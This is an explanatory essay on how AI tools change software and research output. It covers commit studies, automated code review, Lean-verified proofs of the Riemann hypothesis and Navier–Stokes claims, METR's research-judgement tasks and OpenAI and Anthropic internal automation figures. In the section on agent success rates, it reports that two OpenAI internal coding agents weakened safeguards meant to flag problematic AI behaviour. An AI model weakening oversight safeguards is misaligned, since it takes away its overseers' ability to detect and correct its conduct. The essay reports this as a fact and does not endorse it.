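Developers who write more code do not always release proportionately more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied over 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. *Commits*, the individual changes that programmers save, rose by 40% with tools that complete a programmer's lines. The total increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. However, MIT Sloan reports that developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

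Much of the work behind a software release is not coding. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* that engineers also negotiate what the software should do, coordinate with other people, review code and document their decisions. They would not call an agent a software engineer unless it could do this wider work, cooperate with a team and account for its choices. This standard is demanding, and a company might lay off engineers before AI fully met it. But someone would still have to do the non-coding work, and faster coding creates more of it.

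Demirer and colleagues measure the effect with an *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how easily one kind of work can replace another. It is zero when two things are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and increases with ease of replacement. They estimate a low elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort.

A simplified example shows what that means. Suppose that AI work *A* and human work *H* both start at 1 and matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard economic formula gives

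output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* rises to 2.8, matching the 180% increase in commits, and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by only 26%, because the fixed amount of human work would limit it.

The elasticity reflects how people and AI divided the work when Demirer and colleagues collected their data, so it is not a permanent limit. If AI took over more of the human steps, those steps would hold back output less. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. The lack of increase in use is weaker evidence about AI's abilities, because people have limited time to use apps.

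At He and colleagues' company, AI had already begun to take over code review from humans. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a human review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%.

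The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, human review generally declines as signs of automation increase. However, the difference between AI-written and other changes disappears after adjusting for who contributed them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds that 61% of agents' pull requests in popular open-source repositories had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

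Handing review to AI is a step towards replacing engineers, because only they used to do it. It caused no obvious drop in quality at the company He and colleagues studied, where developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. But counting reversals would miss code that still works but has become harder to maintain. They had no data on maintainability or serious failures, and their records end ten months after the company set its target.

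## Can AI do original research without human direction?

AI has now done a large part of the work on some famous mathematical problems. But people chose those problems, and in the best-documented case a mathematician directed the search. Outside mathematics, the evidence that AI can do independent research is much weaker.

Any research project has four parts: choosing a question, planning a way to answer it, carrying out the plan and judging the result. An AI could do one of these very well and still need people for the rest. Judging is easiest to automate in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof.

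### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Most of the recent AI proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software. A Lean proof consists of the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument, all written as code. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from basic logical axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if there is a gap. This check is mechanical, even for a proof that may have taken centuries to find.

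Lean has had bugs, like any software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so people can check a proof with more than one. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Unlike a language model, the kernel follows fixed rules and does not guess.

The kernel can't check whether a theorem means what its author thinks it means. Suppose someone defines a prime as any odd number above 1. They can then easily prove that no prime is even, and the kernel will accept the proof, although 2 is a prime. A person still has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, but these may be only a page long even if the proof runs to thousands of pages. Authors can reduce the risk of a mistake by using Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that many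 mathematicians have already used.

A proof can also pass the check without containing new mathematics. In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set Claude agents to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The agents finished in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic says the verification was what was new, whereas its work on the Riemann hypothesis produced new mathematics. The Fermat project is strong evidence that agents can carry out a huge, precisely specified job almost alone, but it provides little evidence that they can do original research, because mathematicians had already found the proof.

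### How Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is about the *zeta function*. For a complex number *s* whose real part is greater than 1, the function is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and there is a standard way to extend it to other values of *s*. The extended function equals zero at the negative even integers. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½.

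The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes there are up to a number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, then for any *x* above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

√*x* × ln *x* / (8π).

For *x* equal to a trillion, that is an error of at most about 1.1 million in a count of 37.6 billion primes.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. He published a short account and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, certified the proof. In an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), they expressed "full confidence"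 that it is correct.

International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and that separate programs then checked the proof itself. The match rules out the kind of mistake in the example about primes, unless Mathlib's own definition is wrong. The certificate is for the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge's code also contains a proof of a broader version, the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

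Mathematicians have confirmed much less of the proof by reading it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself had not mastered all the mathematical details when he announced the result, and that he plans to write it up properly.

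The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the problem, has not decided whether to award him the prize. Its rules require publication in a refereed journal and two years of scrutiny. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof's code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the newsletter thezvi. At 40 lines a page, that shortens the proof from 435,000 pages to 1,900, short enough for a team of specialists to read. Someone still has to work out which ideas make the proof succeed, because the formal code doesn't explain them.

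### How much of the proof was Claude's?

Alpöge chose the problem, which had interested him since he was a student. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relays his account that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took about six weeks, according to Ekonomist's *Matematik dünyası bu iddiayı konuşuyor*, and Alpöge says that Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

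Claude contributed an important idea and went beyond what an expert, Alpöge, could follow. But Alpöge had first decided where to look, and he knows the field well enough to have recognised a promising direction among many. There is no way to know whether Claude would have found the same path without him.

This division of credit rests on Alpöge's own account. Anyone can check the theorem by running the Lean code, but checking who contributed which idea would require the full record of his conversations with Claude. He works for the company that makes Claude, and the company had started trading on the stock market the day before. He has acknowledged that the timing might look suspicious.

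Brian Conrey, a leading authority on the hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that he didn't think any human had been close to finding such a proof. But according to AFP's report, published by Boursorama as *Un mathématicien annonce la résolution d'un des plus célèbres problèmes du monde* (2026), a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford had independently submitted a different proof, announced within hours of Alpöge's. If that proof holds up, humans may have been closer than Conrey thought.

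### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over its origin

OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, announced on 8 September, looks closer to research without human direction. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Institute's problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Boursorama reports that one of OpenAI's models produced the proposed solution in less than four days.

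OpenAI wrote its results out in full in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Even so, NTV reported in late November that mathematicians thought the proof looked right but had not fully checked it. A Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes theorem can leave more for people to check than one of the Riemann hypothesis, which can be stated in one line once the zeta function is defined. The Navier–Stokes problem needs precise conditions on the starting flow, the forces acting on it and what counts as a solution, and a small change in any of them could make the problem easier.

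The origin of the approach is in dispute. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about his own progress on the problem. He was working with Alpöge on a programme begun by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. He had heard about OpenAI's project and questioned its similarities to his work. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

The answer affects how we judge the model's abilities and who deserves credit. If the model devised the approach from general knowledge of the field, it did the planning as well as the technical work. If it started from a plan that people had already laid out, its achievement was to carry out that plan very quickly. That would still be remarkable, but it would resemble the Fermat project more than a proof from scratch would.

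### Who chose the questions?

| Result | Who chose the question | Who found the approach | Who carried it out | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Anthropic staff | Earlier mathematicians | Claude agents | Lean |
| Zeta-function result, August 2026 | Anthropic staff asked for something harder | Claude, extending earlier work | Claude | Lean and two Anthropic mathematicians |
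| Navier–Stokes | On the Clay Institute's list | Disputed | OpenAI's model | Lean; human review unfinished in November |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Claude, with Alpöge guiding the search | Lean; no human fully understands it yet |

An AI that works on a famous open problem doesn't have to find its own research question. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and the Clay Institute put it on a list of seven great problems in 2000, so it doesn't take good judgement to see that it is worth proving. Most scientists have no such list, and a doctoral student may spend a year finding a question that is new, important and possible to answer.

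The August result in the table is the closest to an exception. Anthropic's staff had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but while trying, it improved on a long-standing result about the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the work to understand it and how it related to earlier research, while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

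Claude therefore recognised that a by-product of a failed attempt might be worth publishing, which takes some judgement. This case was fairly easy, because improving a known result is clearly progress. Proposing a new question that specialists then wanted to work on would have been more impressive.

AI systems also choose many of the smaller questions within a long proof. In the Fermat project, Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, checked one another's statements and proved them. Choosing which steps to attempt matters, because a bad choice can waste days. So AI can choose at least some questions. But an intermediate statement can be judged by whether it helps to prove the theorem, and a project with no agreed goal has no such test.

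Boursorama reports that OpenAI announced solutions to 377 problems in early October. In late November, thezvi listed an Anthropic proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic calculation, are different. This question is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. Such results are good evidence of breadth within mathematics, but their number does not settle whether AI can do original research without human direction. Assessing a system's judgement would also require knowing how many problems it tried, who selected them, and how many of the answers other mathematicians later used.

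### When the answer needs an experiment

Most sciences have nothing like Lean's kernel. An experiment can give the wrong answer by chance, or because of a mistake that nobody notices. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to the way a model is trained, none of which really helps, and accepts a change if a result that good would occur by chance only 5% of the time. On average it will make about five false discoveries, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. An agent that trusted its results would report these as improvements, while a good scientist would suspect chance and repeat the experiments.

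Redwood Research's agents sometimes accepted bad results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also struggle with research judgement, planning experiments and producing reliable results. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

AI does better in empirical work when someone has set a goal that a computer can measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that *fine-tuned* a model, meaning it gave an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight,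 so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

Random assignment makes this better evidence than the participants' own estimates would be, although it was a small trial of a method and covered only one task. It shows that a newer model can be a much better assistant in this kind of research. But METR chose the question, the answer was judged by the script's running time, and a person worked alongside the AI throughout. The trial did not test whether a model would have thought this script worth speeding up, or noticed that a faster version had spoiled the training.

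### Testing research judgement directly

METR tried to measure judgement itself in the capability report of November 2026 by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks.

In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing such tests is part of METR's own work, and it requires judgement because a good test has to measure something important, be possible to run, and be hard to pass by a trick. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

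How bad that is depends on how many human proposals the same staff would find useful, since researchers also discard most of their own ideas. The judges were well qualified, because they design such tests for a living, but they are a small group from one organisation, and people elsewhere might judge the proposals differently.

The models had improved, however. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and those of models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". If the bar is a minimum standard, this rating is compatible with finding none of the designs useful, just as a journal editor might consider a paper competent but not worth publishing.

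In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy suits this test because it separates judging an argument from checking a calculation. A logically valid argument can still be poor, for example because it assumes what it is supposed to prove or answers an objection nobody would raise. Researchers make similar judgments when they read a paper whose equations are correct but whose conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment.

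Philosophy has no answer key, so any such test has to rely on the judgement of people the testers trust. A model that spotted a flaw they had all missed would lose marks for it. This probably matters little while models are clearly worse than people, but it would become a serious problem as they approached the judges' level.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. Two tasks are too few to measure something as varied as research judgement, and neither involves choosing a research direction and dealing with the consequences.

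### Can training produce good judgement?

Pessimists argue that reinforcement learning needs a great many scored attempts, and that success in a new research direction is hard to define and slow to confirm.

Suppose training needs 100,000 scored attempts. If checking a proof takes one minute and a developer can check 1,000 at once, the checking takes less than two hours. If judging a research direction takes three months and the developer can run 100 projects at once, the judging takes 250 years. The scores for research directions would also be less reliable, since a good idea can fail through bad luck.

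Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which fits this view. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI tests have the same bias as the training, because testers also need tasks that a computer can mark, and that the results therefore make AI look more capable than it is.

But developers can get feedback without waiting three months for every score. They could ask experienced researchers to rate proposals, or show a model the plans for old experiments and reward it for predicting which ones worked. A model trained on ratings may learn to write proposals that only sound good, and one trained on old experiments may learn which ideas were fashionable at the time. Still, both methods would provide far more feedback than a human scientist gets, and people somehow learn good judgement from a few dozen projects.

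Judgement might also improve as a side effect of training on proofs and code. Proving something difficult requires abandoning hopeless approaches and recognising when a partial result is useful, and those habits could help in other research. Claude's late suggestion in the Riemann proof shows that a model can produce a valuable idea in a situation no one had trained it for. METR's judgement tasks begin to test whether that ability extends beyond mathematics, and so far the models' results on them are poor but improving.

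*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's November update, quotes a researcher who trains the company's models. The researcher claims to be better than the AI at telling which ideas deserve attention, but is not at all confident that this will last. Most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's newest models still came from people.

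In one year, models went from clearly failing METR's design task to roughly passing it, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that reinforcement learning can never produce research judgement. But two verbal ratings a year apart can't show how fast the gap is closing, and going from a borderline design to one that METR would actually use may require a larger improvement than models have made so far. Because such tasks are hard to score, AI could become much better at choosing research questions before anyone outside the laboratories could measure it.

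## How much research work do AI agents do inside the laboratories?

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, without human help. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts only the tasks its researchers chose to hand over, while Anthropic tries to count all the work.

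### A list of what AI researchers do

Counting the work requires a list of it. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its entries are too vague to track AI research. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks, in six phases:

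1. *Decide* what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. *Design* research ideas and engineering plans.
3. *Build* code and datasets.
4. *Run* training and tests, look after the hardware, and serve finished models to users.
5. *Analyze* experiments, models and other people's work.
6. *Communicate* findings, feedback and decisions.

Each phase has subdivisions. "Run", for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service to customers stable. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI could plausibly automate the parts at very different times. It made finer divisions where a task depends on judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method.

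It then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0. Not used | Nothing |
| 1. Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up |
| 2. Assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3. Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4. Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves |
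| 5. Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective and expects the list to need changes. Agents might never need to write a memo summarizing their results, for instance, if they can communicate in other ways. Future AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research. Even so, the list makes it easier to see which parts of the job a benchmark leaves out. Few tests resemble coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

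### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

In its report of 6 September 2026, OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories. Output grew in every category between January and August. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, research and infrastructure code was the largest category in both months, and technical help and monitoring of training runs also grew notably. High-level planning made up a minimal share.

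This comparison may understate how much planning the agents do, because OpenAI measured output in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Writing a program takes thousands of tokens, while advice to abandon an experiment might take fifty.

Total use has risen fast. At OpenAI's public prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, about $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, when a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that spending can rise for several reasons, including a switch to more expensive models or changes in agents' behaviour. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

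OpenAI also counts *agent-workdays*, each equal to eight hours of an agent's running time. In mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The November report gives 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, which is about 46 hours of running time, or nearly two agents working around the clock. That is up from 0.5, a figure that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates to May. The August figure is per workday of human labour and the October figure is per researcher per calendar day, so they do not give a growth rate.

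An agent-workday is not equivalent to a day of human work, because in eight hours an agent might do what would take a person a month, or produce nothing usable. Token counts are also a poor measure of work done. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025 (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026, *The Shift to Agentic AI*), but the researchers did not make 50 times as many discoveries.

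Signs that researchers ask colleagues for help less often are more informative. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. Agents have probably taken over some of this support work, which used to interrupt both the researcher and the colleague who helped.

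The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly, which would allow more experiments even without better agents.

### Which tasks agents complete

In the report of 18 November, OpenAI estimates how often agents finished a task without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

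Success depended heavily on the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. OpenAI's breakdown by type covers 1 August to 18 October.

| Type of work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
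| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

*Inference* means running a finished model to answer requests. Inference code has to be correct and fast enough to serve many users at once. Monitoring a run can take a person as long as writing inference code, but they spend much of that time waiting and looking at charts. Two tasks that take people equally long can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

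Agents' low success rate on training and test environments matters because reinforcement learning depends on them. A flawed environment can reward a model for the wrong behaviour, and the damage may show only after expensive training. If agents fail at seven in ten of these jobs, people still have to do much of the work on the environments that future models will learn from.

A high success rate also does not show what else an agent did while working on its tasks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

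### How a computer decides whether an agent succeeded

For its September report, OpenAI used an *agentic classifier*, an AI agent that looks for evidence of how each task turned out. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would need, because nobody had timed a person doing the same work. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two sets of results do not form a single series.

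The September charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can distort a success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier labels 35 as successes, 35 as failures and 30 as uncertain. The reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 35% to 65%. Failures may be harder to recognise than successes, because a researcher who gives up on an agent might close the window, while working code ends up in the company's software.

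The other difficulty is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI acknowledges that their choices may have changed between March and October. Suppose agents always complete 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 20% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 22%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and 60% of the tasks they delegate are easy, the rate more than doubles to 46%, even though the agents have not improved.

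Some shift of this kind probably happened. Technical help and monitoring both grew notably between January and August, and they had the highest success rates of any type of work in the November report. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, which could have lowered the success rate. Johnston and colleagues saw a similar change among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

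A change in delegation is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because models improved over the same months on METR's tests, where users do not choose the tasks. The published rates cannot show how much of the rise is due to better models. OpenAI could find out by giving an older model a random sample of October's tasks.

### Is this a research intern?

OpenAI claims to have an automated research intern that can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but the success rates above only cover tasks of up to eight hours. Extending those rates with METR's S-shaped curve suggests that agents would finish a task of three eight-hour days unaided about 17% of the time, though this is a rough guess from two data points.

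A human intern who finished one assignment in six would not get a job offer, but OpenAI's definition allows for direction. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that proportion were the same in October, agents would have completed more than 70% of such tasks, counting those where people helped. The proportion may well have fallen by then, but help clearly makes a large difference.

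Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information in July that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. An expert who has supervised interns is a reasonable judge of that, but Brown works for the company that sells the model. "Most tasks" may also leave out much of what makes an intern useful, such as remembering what went wrong two months earlier.

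OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible under the company's own modest definition. The published evidence is strongest for tasks that take less than a day, and OpenAI would have to publish results for multi-day tasks to show that its agents meet the rest of the definition.

### What the staff value, and who had the ideas

OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

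By that answer, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without them. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The true figure is probably lower, because ten people who share the same chips usually produce less than ten times as much as one. Respondents may also have been imagining the disruption of suddenly losing tools they rely on. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

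In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, Infobae reports. The poll's question is close to the test for "High" self-improvement ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and judging by this small poll, the newest model easily passes that test.

OpenAI also interviewed researchers about the main ideas behind two recent models. The researchers credited people with all the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, although AI had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, their answers varied by team. Researchers who worked on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said a person had come up with the main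 idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

The interviews rely on a small number of people's memories of conversations. It is hard to say who had an idea when one side proposed it and the other made it work, a problem that also arises with the Riemann proof. The interviews do show that at least one team now regards AI as a source of ideas as well as labour. They are weak evidence of a trend, because the two models came out about eleven weeks apart and the interviews covered only a sample of the ideas.

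Interviewees also complained of "AI slop", poor work that people have to check closely before using it in anything expensive.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic uses the word "leads" in its index much as Epoch AI does for level 4 of its scale. The index weights each task by the human working time it takes, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude's share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

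In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer made one decision instead of spending hours on the fault. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran with full autonomy.

The weights can greatly affect the result. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a week on debugging and 50 on planning, and Claude then takes over the debugging, leaving people only 5 hours a week of supervising it. Claude leads 50% of the work if the weights are the original hours, but only 9% (5 of 55 hours) if they are the new ones. An index that keeps updating its weights could therefore fall as automation succeeds, because the work people still do would count for more.

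Another weakness is that Claude produced some of the ratings. A model that misjudges how well it did a task may make the same mistake when it rates its ability to do such tasks. Outsiders would trust the index more if human engineers had rated a random sample of the tasks and Anthropic had published how often their ratings matched Claude's.

Anthropic's 26% might represent more automation than OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks that its researchers delegate. If they delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents completed 46% of those, the agents would be completing 23% of all such tasks alone. OpenAI has not said what share of its research work its staff delegate. However, Anthropic's standard is easier to meet in one respect, because a person may correct Claude during a task that it leads, whereas OpenAI's November figures exclude tasks in which anyone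 intervened.

### How much code AI writes

The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes is much larger than the share of its research that Claude leads. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Headlines about the paper differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* matches the company's figure, while The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher one.

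The figures of over 80% for code and 26% for research tasks are compatible, because writing code is only part of most tasks in Epoch AI's list. Claude could write all the code for an experiment without leading the task if a researcher designs the experiment, monitors it and interprets the result.

As Claude writes more code, people at Anthropic have more to review, and review has become the bottleneck. The Next Web reports that the company sees this as an example of *Amdahl's law*, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

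OpenAI's mathematicians had similar trouble after the company released a large set of AI-written mathematics on 6 October. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, then made more corrections later that month. Mathematics is easier to check than most research, so a laboratory that produces thousands of experimental results with AI might need far more people to review them.

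### Naam's comparison with METR's tests

AI can do a week's work on METR's tests, but OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the tests are badly misleading about work inside AI companies. He uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini Argon, though the Google chart covers only one period.

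Naam estimates the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time and compares it with the time horizon that METR's tests would suggest for a model of the same general ability. He estimates the latter from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. A rise of about five ECI points has accompanied each doubling of METR's 80% horizon.

| Company | 80% horizon on internal tasks | Ratio reported by Naam | Implied horizon on METR's scale |
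|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes (adjusted) | 33 | About 9 hours |
| Google | About 9 minutes | 41 | About 6 hours |

The last column is the product of the two before it. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated task lengths in real work by a factor of more than 100.

He raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much.

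A rough check supports Naam's figure for OpenAI. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's October success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two bands, also gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, although the check doesn't adjust for impossible tasks. Both success rates are far below 80%, so estimating how agents do on 16-minute tasks involves a lot of guesswork.

The gap is smaller, but still very large, at a 50% success rate, which is much closer to the published data. The same curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's newest tests, which is about 18 times as long.

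### Are the tasks and the standards alike?

The human times behind the two horizons are not equivalent. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own specialists, who may be up to ten times as fast as the programmers whom METR times, that difference alone could reduce Naam's ratios from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. His ratio of 18 at 50% would fall to about 2, close to the gap that Redwood Research estimated in March. But ten is the top of the range, and OpenAI's estimates might not be for specialists. Naam is still right that his gaps are larger than tenfold.

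Success also means different things in METR's tests and in the November figures. METR gives an agent a task that it believes can be done, with everything the agent needs, and a computer scores the result. An OpenAI researcher may type a vague request, see the agent misunderstand it and add a sentence of explanation. A new human employee would also ask questions, but in the November figures an agent that needed the explanation is not counted as succeeding unaided, even if it then does hours of good work.

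Some requests may be impossible for anyone to complete. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete only 80% of them, however short they were. An 80% horizon is therefore very sensitive to the share of bad requests and to Naam's adjustment for them. There is no figure for how often OpenAI's own researchers would complete these tasks from the same instructions without asking anyone a question.

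Researchers may also take less care with a request to an agent than with one to a colleague. When another attempt takes little effort, it can make sense to give four agents a hasty description and keep the best result. The researcher would then accept three failures out of four, even though the success rate would be only 25%. The records may also include weaker models used to save money, whereas METR's horizon is for one model.

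In Naam's favour, researchers presumably keep some tasks for themselves because they expect an agent to fail. If they delegated everything, agents' success rates could be lower than the published ones, which would widen the gap between METR's tests and real work.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Applying the same curve to the published rates for March and October gives a similar result at 80%, with the horizon rising only from about 13 minutes to 16. But the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 133, a factor of 2.6 in seven months, compared with a factor of 3.9 at METR's newest doubling time of 3.6 months. Progress at OpenAI therefore looks somewhat slower than on METR's tests at a 50% success rate, and far slower only at 80%, where the estimates are weakest. Changes in what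 researchers delegated could have distorted both results.

Even a ratio of 33 is only about five doublings, which would take about a year and a half at METR's newest rate. Naam makes the same point about exponential growth, so his argument depends on agents improving more slowly at real work than on the tests. If they do, nobody can estimate when agents will be able to do a week of laboratory research just by shifting the dates on METR's chart by a fixed delay.

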